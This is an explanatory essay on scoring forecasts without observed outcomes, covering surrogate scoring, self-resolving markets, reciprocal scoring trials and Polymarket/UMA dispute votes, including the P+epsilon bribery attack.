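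The same problem arises when an organiser uses a market price as a temporary outcome. Many questions in a test of AI forecasters will still be open when the organiser wants results, so the organiser may score forecasts against the prediction-market price at that point. Suppose one model copies the market's price of 0.60, while another finds evidence that the true probability is 0.85 and forecasts that. If the price is 0.62 a month later, the copier's squared-error penalty is 0.0004 and the better model's is 0.053. But their expected penalties against the event are 0.19 and 0.13, so the temporary scores rank them in the wrong order.

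If the organiser scores forecasts against the market price at the time they were made, no model can appear better than the market. Scoring against a later price rewards a model that anticipates where the market will move. Both methods can expose forecasts that are wildly off while the outcomes are still unknown, but I would want real outcomes before believing that any model beats the market.

### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

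Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start from a reference answer that is sometimes wrong and adjust the penalty to cancel the errors. Let e₁ be the chance that the reference answer is No when the truth is Yes, and e₀ the chance that it is Yes when the truth is No. If S(p, Yes) and S(p, No) are the ordinary penalties for a forecast p, the corrected penalties are

- if the reference answer is Yes: [(1 − e₀) S(p, Yes) − e₁ S(p, No)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)
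- if the reference answer is No: [(1 − e₁) S(p, No) − e₀ S(p, Yes)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

Suppose both error rates are 0.2 and the forecast is 0.8. The ordinary Brier penalties are 0.04 for Yes and 0.64 for No. The corrected ones are

(0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.16 for Yes, and

(0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.84 for No.

If the event happens, the reference answer is Yes 80% of the time, and the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, the same as if the forecast had been scored against the actual outcome. If the event doesn't happen, the average is 0.2 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.64, which also matches the penalty from the actual outcome. The negative penalty offsets the large penalty that a good forecast gets when the reference answer is wrong.

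Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 should report 0.8 with the correction, but 0.68 without it, because 0.68 is the probability that the reference answer will be Yes. The correction requires the right error rates. If the organiser assumes error rates of 0.2 when they are really 0.3, the best report is 0.70.

The correction also adds noise. In the example, it widens the gap between the two possible penalties from 0.6 to 1.0, and with error rates of 0.4 the gap would be 3.0. The formula divides by zero at error rates of 0.5, because the reference answer is then no more informative than a coin toss.

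Organisers rarely know the error rates, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from the forecasts alone. For each question, the organiser picks three people and turns each forecast into a Yes or No by a random draw, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes Yes 70% of the time. The organiser then counts how often, across the questions, a given draw is Yes, a given pair are both Yes, and all three are Yes. If the true answer is Yes for 70% of the questions and each draw is wrong 20% of the time, these frequencies will be about 0.62, 0.46 and 0.36. They give three equations for three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of questions whose answer is Yes.

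The same frequencies would also appear if only 30% of the answers were Yes and the draws were wrong 80% of the time, so the organiser has to know whether Yes or No is the more common true answer. With that knowledge, the organiser can tell reviewers who are right about 80% of papers from reviewers who are wrong about 80%, which isn't possible from agreement alone. This doesn't work if exactly half the papers are good.

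With enough people and questions, honesty is each person's best policy whatever the others do, as long as their answers carry some information. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. If everyone always gives the same answer, the organiser detects that the reference answer is worthless and pays nothing.

The proof assumes that the questions are similar in advance, that each person follows the same policy on all of them, and that people's errors are independent once the truth is fixed. The last condition is the most likely to fail. If everyone pastes the questions into the same chatbot and reports its Yes or No, all three draws always match. The equations then give error rates of zero, and the organiser treats the chatbot's answers as the truth.

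### Finding good forecasters

Liu and colleagues tested their surrogate scores on 14 collections of human forecasts. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from a similar contest called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven from MIT studies with questions on subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. In nine of the 14, forecasters' surrogate scores correlated with their real Brier scores at above 0.8. Of the people in the top tenth by surrogate score, 40% were also in the top tenth by real Brier score.

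The method needs plenty of data. When Liu and colleagues kept only four or five forecasts per question, its correlation still exceeded 0.5 in at least half of the collections, but proxy scoring now exceeded 0.8 more often than the method did.

An organiser can also use these scores to decide whose forecasts to combine. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, averaged only the forecasts of the top tenth of people on each question, or the top ten people if that was more. They compared this with averaging everyone, again on 14 collections from the same three projects:

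| How they chose the top forecasters | Collections where this was significantly better | Collections where it was significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy, known in hindsight | 13 | 0 |
| Surrogate scores | 8 | 1 |
| Proxy scores, extremised average | 7 | 2 |

So the scores capture a good part of what an organiser would gain from knowing people's real accuracy, but not all of it.

Other people's forecasts are least reliable as a substitute for the outcome when the crowd is often wrong. In one MIT collection, the majority was right on only 58% of the questions. Averaging everyone's forecasts gave a Brier penalty of 0.452, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. Choosing forecasters by proxy score raised the penalty to 0.574, while choosing them by surrogate score lowered it to 0.359. The proxy score rewards agreement with an extremised average, and extremising a wrong average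 moves it further from the truth. The surrogate method includes an estimate of how often people are wrong, but in another MIT collection it still raised the penalty from 0.473 to 0.522.

### Markets that settle themselves

The *self-resolving market* of Srinivasan and colleagues collects forecasts one at a time. Each trader sees all the earlier forecasts, makes one and leaves. After each forecast, the market ends with some small probability. It then scores the earlier forecasts against the last one, except that the final few traders get a flat fee instead of a score.

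Let q′ be the forecast a trader finds on arrival, q the one they leave behind and r the final forecast. The trader earns

r ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′)).

Someone who moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.60 gains 0.10 if the market ends at 0.80 and loses 0.10 if it ends at 0.30. The organiser can also run this as a market in contracts, where a Yes contract pays 80 cents if the final forecast is 0.80. Since the organiser pays only for changes, the payments add up to what a single move from the opening forecast to the final one would earn. If the market opens at 0.50, the organiser pays at most ln 2, or 0.69, per unit of stake, plus the flat fees.

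The final trader needs a lot of evidence that the earlier traders lack. Otherwise, a trader can gain by misleading whoever comes next, as Omar could by exaggerating to a poorly informed reviewer. She can even gain by calling an event likely when her evidence suggests it is slightly unlikely. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, a trader whose evidence leads her to 0.49 improves her log score from −0.693 to −0.055 by claiming 0.99 instead, if the trader whose forecast determines her score knows almost nothing and believes her. If enough well-informed traders came after her, their evidence would outweigh the lie.

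The number of later traders that guarantees honesty depends heavily on how finely people's evidence varies. If each trader's evidence is either favourable or unfavourable and points the right way 70% of the time, the theorem guarantees honesty when the final forecast includes the evidence of six later traders. Now suppose favourable evidence comes in two slightly different strengths, one of which should move a forecast from 0.50 to 0.69 and the other to 0.71. The number rises to 105, because a trader with the weaker kind risks very little by claiming the stronger. Fewer traders may be enough in practice, but real evidence varies more finely than in these examples.

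Suppose the organiser wants about 20 scored traders and needs a gap of six. Ending the market with probability 1/26 after each forecast gives an average of 26 traders, and the last six get the flat fee. Traders don't know when they are near the end, and each has a 79% chance of being scored when they forecast. This gives all of them a reason to be careful and honest, including the final trader, whose forecast determines the scores.

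The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Traders are rational, care only about their expected payment, and know this about each other.
- They share a common prior.
- Different signals always lead to different forecasts.
- Signals are independent given the true answer.
- Every trader knows at least a minimum amount, and no single signal is too decisive.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that all of these assumptions except the last are close to those behind standard proofs for ordinary prediction markets. But if traders violate them, an ordinary market still pays out on the event, while a self-resolving market has only forecasts to base its payouts on.

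Traders could still agree to give the same forecast whatever their evidence. Everyone after the first trader would then earn zero, because they wouldn't improve on the previous forecast. This makes such an agreement less tempting than in the Halloween game, where claiming M&M's every time earned a high reward. But if the first trader expects everyone to say 1, she can move the market from 0.50 to 1 and earn the whole 0.69.

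Scoring each trader against the forecast made, say, ten places later would pay people sooner than waiting for the end, but it is a much worse method. Traders could alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1. Each would then move the forecast as far as possible and still agree perfectly with the person ten places later, so their payments would have no limit.

### What if someone wants the wrong price?

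All of this assumes that traders care only about their payments from the market. But for many questions worth asking, some people also care about the answer, such as those at a company whose product the market is judging.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.70 and a manipulator pushes the price down to 0.30. In an ordinary market, anyone who knows better can buy a contract for 30 cents that pays 70 cents on average, so traders who correct the price profit at the manipulator's expense. In a market that settles on its own price, the contract pays only the final price. If the manipulator has enough money to hold the price at 0.30, a trader who tries to correct it earns nothing, and other traders may do better by going along with the manipulator.

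Srinivasan and colleagues' design offers some protection against manipulation. Each person forecasts only once, so a lone manipulator adds only one bad forecast, and in the market of 26 has about a 4% chance of making the final one. The organiser can also average several late forecasts, or put trusted people at the end if any are available. But a manipulator with 20 accounts could do a lot of damage, and the proof doesn't cover people who will accept a loss to get the price they want.

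Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, are more optimistic about ordinary traders. To coordinate, traders need something that all of them will notice, and the only obvious candidate is the question itself. So traders should take the question at face value and expect others to do the same. Stock markets are a partial precedent because investors earn money mostly from later prices but still pay attention to companies' profits.

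In one experiment, six participants traded for ten rounds on the share of black balls in a virtual urn. Each round, three people traded in a market that settled on the real share, and the other three traded in one that settled on its own closing price. Every minute, participants learned the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. The markets closed at a random time after the fifth draw, so nobody could safely wait to place the last bet. Participants started with £10 and could add to it or lose it.

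The two kinds of market did about equally well, at least among six people who had no reason to manipulate anything. The self-resolving markets had a lower average squared error, 0.012 against 0.033 for the ordinary markets, but nearly all of that difference comes from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% when the true share was 28%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014.

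Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that 20 small markets are too few for statistical conclusions. Their instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability, which may have encouraged people to take the question at face value. Afterwards, only four of the six could clearly explain the difference between the two kinds of market, and one of those four said they had traded the same way in both because it wasn't clear what else they could do.

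The players in the Halloween game did find an alternative to honest reporting, but they played many rounds with the same partners, and one fixed answer always paid best. The traders had no such answer because the urn changed every round. Traders in a self-resolving market that repeated the same question every month might behave more like the Halloween players.

A later experiment, reported in Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets*, supports the original finding. Prices in matched pairs of self-resolving and ordinary markets moved together much more than prices in randomly paired ones, and the two kinds of market were practically equal in accuracy. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams left manipulation to future work, but they suspected that even a slight sign of it might break the convention of taking questions at face value.

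Play money would make long-running markets easier to organise, because traders wouldn't have to tie up savings for years. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams cite one comparison that found play-money markets as accurate as real-money ones and another that gave real money a small advantage. A third found no difference for politics and sports. But those markets all settled on events, so players who wanted to be right knew they would find out whether they were. In a self-resolving market, play-money traders can push the price around for fun without risking real money or the embarrassment of being proved wrong by an outcome.

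Self-resolution looks safer as a fallback. Many markets depend on an event that may never happen, such as a replication study, and organisers usually refund everyone if it doesn't. They could instead settle those markets at the final price. Suppose the replication has a one in four chance of taking place, and a manipulator holds the price at 0.30 until the market closes, when the evidence supports 0.70. A contract bought at 30 cents is then worth 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30, or 40 cents, on average. The expected profit from correcting the price is 10 cents, a quarter of what an ordinary market would offer, but it no longer depends on the manipulator giving up.

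## How accurate are forecasters who are paid to predict each other?

In the main trial of reciprocal scoring, some people could win money by matching a panel of skilled forecasters, and others could win it for accuracy. The two groups predicted events about equally well, but the panel members were themselves trying to predict events. When two teams were trying only to match each other's forecasts, they agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives but expected far too few deaths.

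### How the method should work

Karger, Monrad and colleagues intend reciprocal scoring for people with strong forecasting records. The organiser divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Participants know from the start that they are trying to match other people's forecasts, whereas with proxy and surrogate scores they can forecast the event itself and leave the comparison to the organiser.

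Paying teams to predict each other is meant to make each team look for the truth because it expects the other to do the same. But the teams may instead agree on an uninformative answer. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number, so agreeing on any of the three is an equilibrium.

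Suppose that Anna always does the modelling, that Bob and Charlie know this, and that everyone who does the modelling gets the same figure. Bob and Charlie can win only by matching Anna, so they will do the modelling too if the prize is large enough. They don't need to know which colleague does it, and the same argument applies to a million forecasters.

This result depends heavily on the all-or-nothing prize. A single hard worker can keep everyone else from winning that prize, but barely moves a median. Suppose two teams of twelve each have one hard worker like Anna, who says 500 million, and eleven lazy forecasters who say 100 million. Both medians are 100 million, so the lazy forecasters score perfectly and the hard workers do badly. Karger and colleagues use the median in practice, and under that rule hard workers have to make up about half of each team before laziness stops being the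 better strategy.

Their more general model has forecasters who care about both the truth and the prize. Each works to get a private estimate, and a bigger prize makes them work harder and get better estimates. But these forecasters share no information at the start, which removes the main problem with beauty contests. Adding a public estimate brings the problem back. In the earlier tutoring example, where the public estimate is 2 points and the true gain is 10, honest forecasts average 6. If forecasters care equally about being right and about matching the average forecast, their forecasts average 4.7. If matching matters nine times as much as being right, the average is 2.7. A bigger prize therefore also pulls forecasts towards what everyone already knows.

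### Bias, secrets, laziness and cheating

Karger and colleagues list four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest hard work, and suggest remedies for each.

A forecaster who is paid to predict another team's forecast, and who thinks that team is too optimistic about pandemics, does best by matching its optimistic forecast. The remedy is to recruit people with good records and make sure they all know each other's records. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that otherwise strong forecasters predict that the weak ones will give a weak answer, and everyone converges on it. Good records offer some protection, but people mostly earn them on short-run questions, which might never reveal a bias about the next century.

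Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything they think the other team won't find, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. For a team of twelve, the size used in their policy tournament, it is 28%. Both figures assume that the chances are independent, which they won't be if nobody on the team reads the language.

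Suggested ways to discourage laziness include choosing forecasters who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges reward good explanations. The last suggestion brings back a judge, but only to evaluate the forecasters' reasoning.

Forecasters can also cheat. For example, two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and skip the research. To discourage this, organisers can keep team membership anonymous, monitor how people reason, use more than two teams, or compare each forecast with that of a randomly chosen person on another team. Astral Codex Ten doubts that these measures would stop a dedicated cheater, but adds that people can in theory cheat in any tournament and most tournaments still work well enough.

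### A trial with questions that had answers

In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in Central Park and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, and the middle one served as their best guess.

The forecasters were in three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the prizes would go to the five who came closest to the average forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people who had finished in roughly the top 2% of earlier tournaments. The control group had a lottery for the same prizes, so accuracy didn't affect their chances of winning.

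The table gives each group's median error on a scale where zero is the control group's average and lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raise its average.

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
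| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The best guesses of the reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.40), and both groups' were more accurate than the control group's. Karger and colleagues had chosen best guesses as their main measure in advance. The reciprocal and Brier groups spent about the same time on the survey, 44 and 41 minutes respectively.

The other measure favoured Brier scoring (p = 0.03), but it isn't a very good measure. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so a person can improve their expected score by giving the same number for all five percentiles instead of an honest range. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain its lead.

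The main result doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. The mean error (not the median) was 0.18 below the control group's under Brier scoring and 0.12 below it under reciprocal scoring. With groups of this size, the real difference between the methods could range from slightly in favour of reciprocal scoring to about 0.19 in favour of Brier scoring, which is about as large as Brier scoring's whole benefit over the control group.

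A bigger limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, so the reciprocal group was predicting people who were predicting events. Participants were instead told that the panel's scores would depend on matching other superforecasters, but their instructions also said that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. They had no contact with the panel and no way of learning its quirks, so they had little to aim for besides accuracy.

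The reciprocal group didn't match the panel especially well. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median best guess was closer to the panel's. For new cases in India, the panel's median was about 75,000, the Brier group's 118,000 and the reciprocal group's 122,000. The prize for matching experts seems to have worked mainly by giving forecasters a reason to take the questions seriously. The result is weak evidence about accuracy in a closed loop, in which every group earns its score by matching another group that is doing the same.

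### Thirteen pandemic policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tried a closed loop. Two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records predicted American deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then if the government immediately imposed one of 11 policies or one of two bundles of policies. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days of the two weeks, after which they could read their teammates' messages and see their own team's median.

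The median forecaster thought that a three-week stay-at-home order would save 27,500 lives in 2020, a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people would save 7,500, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine would save none. The highest estimate was 48,000, for the stay-at-home order combined with a mask mandate and free masks. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation for deaths in 2021 was 0.85, but this figure covers only five of the 13 policies.

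The forecasts that assumed no new policy were much too low. The median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the forecasters gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, a figure the country had passed by the end of September.

At least one well-known model was still producing similar figures for 2020 in late September, so the error wasn't careless. It also doesn't invalidate the ranking, because the estimated effect of a policy is the difference between two forecasts, and an error that affects both equally cancels out. But this error probably didn't affect both equally, because a policy that prevents infections should save more lives when more people are going to die. The error for 2020 was about twice the largest saving that the forecasters expected from any policy.

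The estimate of lives saved depends on how one combines the forecasts. Subtracting the group's median forecast with a mask mandate from its median without one gives 30,000. Taking the median of the forecasters' individual differences gives 20,750, which drops the mandate below a ban on gatherings of more than ten people.

Afterwards, 19 of the participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average gap between their beliefs and their reports at 15%, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. To explain the gap, seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. Four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information it lacked. The theory predicts these departures, and they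 appeared even among people the organisers had chosen for skill and seriousness.

### What can agreement between similar teams show?

The teams' rankings would not have matched so closely if forecasters had been guessing at random, or if each team had convinced itself of its own peculiar theory. A poor match would have been more informative, because it would have shown that at least one team was wrong.

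The organisers paid the teams for agreeing, so some of their agreement is a result of the payments. Both teams also came from the small community of tournament forecasters and could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. If each team's forecast of deaths has a typical error of 80,000 that it shares with the other team, and a separate typical error of 20,000, the two teams' total errors have a correlation of 0.94. Averaging their forecasts then cuts the typical error only from about 82,000 to 81,000. Karger and colleagues merged the teams partly on the grounds that averaging independent groups cancels opposing biases, but it can't cancel a bias that both teams have.

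Some of the agreement required no forecasting skill, because two of the five options in the 2021 ranking were bundles of measures. Almost anyone would expect a mask mandate, a stay-at-home order and free masks together to save more lives than any one of them alone.

Karger and colleagues also compared the ranking with later research. One study of 114 European regions found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, as the forecasters expected, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, though the forecasters had ranked them as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their version of the order was considerably stricter than many of the recommendations and requirements used in the United States. Astral Codex Ten offers another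 explanation, that researchers measured what such orders added to existing restrictions, while forecasters counted those restrictions as part of the order.

Astral Codex Ten compared the forecasters' order with the study it considered the best, and thought it looked roughly right. It wasn't very impressed, because the forecasters could have found the same study and reported its results. In that case, reciprocal scoring would get people to find and summarise the leading paper. That might help a government in a hurry, but it wouldn't provide an independent check on the paper.

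The tournament also had no control group, such as a third team working on the same policies under a different arrangement. We therefore can't tell how much reciprocal scoring contributed and how much came from putting two dozen good forecasters on the problem.

Agreement between teams would be more informative if the teams were less similar. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal by Scoblic and others to identify four schools of thought on Chinese foreign policy and ask forecasters to predict what each school would say. To do well, a forecaster has to understand four different arguments and can't use teammates' opinions as a shortcut, but the organiser still has to decide which school is right.

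### Forecasting human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, used the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks from artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked partly in teams and could win prizes for persuasive explanations.

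Reciprocal scoring applied to forecasts for years after 2030, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and they scored well if those predictions were accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed this pairing, which they call shadowing, because it gives forecasters feedback within days on questions that events won't settle for decades.

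Asking for both numbers removes a defect of the two-team design, because Omar no longer has to choose between them. He can give 0.80 as his own view of the claim and 0.55 as his prediction of what others will say. But his score then depends only on the second number, so he has no direct incentive to get the first one right, although studying the question probably helps with both.

The people who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. In Hadshar's figures, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median probabilities by 2100:

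| Group | People | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29–30 | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

Trusting the best-scoring experts over the rest would cut the experts' estimate of extinction risk by a factor of twelve, but the lower estimate comes from only five people.

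Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may come more from familiarity with each other than from insight.

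*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This would be expected if people assume that others think roughly as they do, a tendency the Bayesian truth serum also relies on. People with unusually high estimates would then get poor reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about AI. This can't be the full explanation, because the best-scoring superforecasters gave estimates well below their own group's median, and projecting their own views would have lowered their scores too.

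In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events. Reciprocal scoring doesn't help if the organiser uses squared error. Someone who predicts a group median of 3% when it is really 0.38% is wrong by a factor of about eight, but receives only about a fifteenth of the penalty for predicting 40% when the median is 50%. A score based on ratios would treat the first error as larger, but the results of a tournament could then depend on whether people wrote 0.001% or 0.0001%.

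### Do people who predict their peers also predict events?

If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events, the low estimates in the table deserve extra weight, and organisers have a quick way to find out whose long-run forecasts to trust. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe the two skills as highly correlated, at least in the short run, and cite the 2021 paper. But the main result of that paper's trial was that two groups with different incentives were about equally accurate, which could be true even if the people who best predicted the panel were no better than others at predicting events. Hadshar also mentions evidence of a link in short-run forecasts, but says it is unclear whether the link holds in long-run ones.

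Proxy scores in the Good Judgment Project offer some support, because they picked the better of two forecasters nearly as often as real outcomes did. However, those scores compared people's forecasts of events with the crowd's, and nobody in that tournament was trying to guess what the crowd would say.

By mid-2025, 38 of the existential risk tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both groups clearly beat the public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

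Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts made larger errors on these topics.

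These results are some evidence against treating reciprocal scores as a measure of foresight. Superforecasters were better at predicting other people's forecasts, but they were no better overall at predicting events, and they did worse on AI. However, the results compare two groups, so they don't show whether the superforecasters who best predicted their peers were also the most accurate about events.

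The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, but these two findings don't show whether reciprocal scores were related to accuracy. If the correlation between reciprocal scores and risk estimates were −0.3, and accuracy were uncorrelated with risk estimates, the correlation between reciprocal scores and accuracy could still be anything from −0.95 to 0.95.

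A direct test would compare each person's reciprocal scores with their accuracy on events. It would have to analyze superforecasters and experts separately, because the superforecasters' familiarity with one another would otherwise confound the result. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years instead of three.

Even a strong correlation over eight years might not settle whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. In his interview with Rodriguez, Karger describes a later project in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring their views closer together. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. They expected the best question to close that gap by about one percentage point.

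## What happens when real platforms settle questions by vote?

The experiments described so far used modest prizes, and most participants had no stake in the answer. On Polymarket, a vote can settle a market in which people have traded hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of the voters have bet in that market themselves. Very few markets go to a vote. When one does, the official answer is whatever most of the voting power supports, and voters on the winning side earn money from those on the losing side.

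### How a token vote works

Polymarket hands the job to UMA, a separate system whose tokens anyone can buy. Polymarket's *Resolution* guide sets out the steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. Other people have two hours to dispute it by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. A dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to a vote.
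4. After a day or two of debate in UMA's chat channels, token holders vote for about two days.

The winner of the dispute gets their own bond back and half of the loser's. Each token carries one vote, so a person with a million tokens outvotes 999 people with a thousand each. After the vote, voters in the majority receive some of the minority's tokens, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*.

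Augur, an older platform, settles questions through rounds of staking instead of a single vote. Its token holders stake tokens on an answer, and anyone who disagrees must stake more on another. Each further dispute needs a larger stake. Suppose 100 tokens back No and a disputer puts 200 on Yes. If Yes becomes final, the No side loses its 100 tokens. Augur destroys 20 of them and gives 80 to the disputer, a return of 40%.

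If a dispute reaches 2.5% of all tokens, Augur splits the token into separate versions, one for each answer, and holders have up to 60 days to choose one. *Augur* (2015), the platform's design paper, assumes that nobody will trade where the voters have lied, so tokens in a false version become worthless. An attacker would have to sacrifice about half of all tokens. They could steal at most the money in Augur's open markets plus the money at stake in outside markets that copy Augur's answers, which the paper puts at up to half the amount in Augur's own. The attack therefore loses money if all the tokens together are worth more than three times the money in Augur's markets. That calculation depends on traders recognising the false version and caring enough to leave it.

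Both systems pay people for siding with the winners, so they share the weakness of output agreement. A voter may be 90% sure that the right answer is No, but if she thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will say Yes, voting Yes is more likely to pay. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, argues that the system often works because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to settle on. That is convincing for a football score, but less so for a question about what a word in the rules means. *SoK* adds that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early on. UMA partly guards against this with what *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) calls a commit-reveal vote, in which holders submit sealed votes and open them later, but large holders can still announce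 their views in the chat.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

In January 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described an attack that Andrew Miller had devised against votes of this kind. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), P is the reward for voting with the majority and epsilon is a small extra sum.

Suppose the true answer is No, and each voter earns $10 for being in the majority. A briber wants Yes to win, and promises $11 to everyone who votes Yes, but only if No wins. These are one voter's earnings:

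| | Most others vote No | Most others vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Votes No | $10 | $0 |
| Votes Yes without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Votes Yes with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, voting Yes pays more whatever the others do. If everyone votes Yes for that reason, Yes wins, the condition for paying the bribe isn't met, and the briber pays nothing. Voters don't need to expect the attack to succeed, because the briber bears the risk of failure.

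Voters need to believe the briber will pay. If 1,000 people have one vote each and the attack narrowly fails, the briber owes 499 of them $11 each, or $5,489. A system can raise that sum by making voters put down a deposit and taking it from those in the minority. With a $100 deposit, the briber has to promise each voter $111, and a narrow failure would cost $55,389. Buterin points out that the attack still works in principle, but only for someone who can show they have the money.

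Another defence is for 51% of the voters to stay honest while 49% vote Yes and collect the bribe. That would earn the group the most money, but each honest voter would earn more by joining the 49%, so the plan fails. Competing bribes don't cancel out neatly either. In *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, the briber whose answer wins pays nothing, and the losing briber pays the voters who backed the losing answer.

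The argument assumes that people vote only for money. Voters who are sure the bribe will fail expect to give up only $1 by staying honest, compared with $10 if they are sure it will succeed. A modest preference for honesty could therefore defeat the attack if voters expect others to share it. Buterin notes that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived.

Polymarket's voters may not need a bribe to vote for a wrong answer, because they can bet on it. Once the true answer is clear, contracts on the other answer become very cheap, so someone could buy a million of them at 2 cents each and collect $1 million if the vote goes the wrong way. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this strategy and points out that UMA has no independent check on a vote that someone has captured. A captured vote should lower the value of UMA's tokens, but that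 loss is unrelated to how much the attacker can win in a particular market.

### How common are disputes?

Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, looked at 529,408 Polymarket markets with public dispute histories. Traders challenged the proposed answer at least once in 1,634 of them, or 0.31%. Fewer markets reach a vote, because a vote requires two disputes. A Polymarket spokeswoman gave a figure of 0.2% in Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*.

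These percentages make disputes look rarer than they are on questions that need judgment. About three quarters of the markets in Mahrous's full sample date from 2026, when Polymarket was adding huge numbers of repetitive contracts that leave little to argue about, such as ones on the price of a cryptocurrency over 15 minutes. Disputed markets made up 0.31% of the markets but 8.6% of the trading, so the average disputed market had about 28 times as much trading as the average market.

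The number of disputes is also growing. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 bets had triggered disputes in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025.

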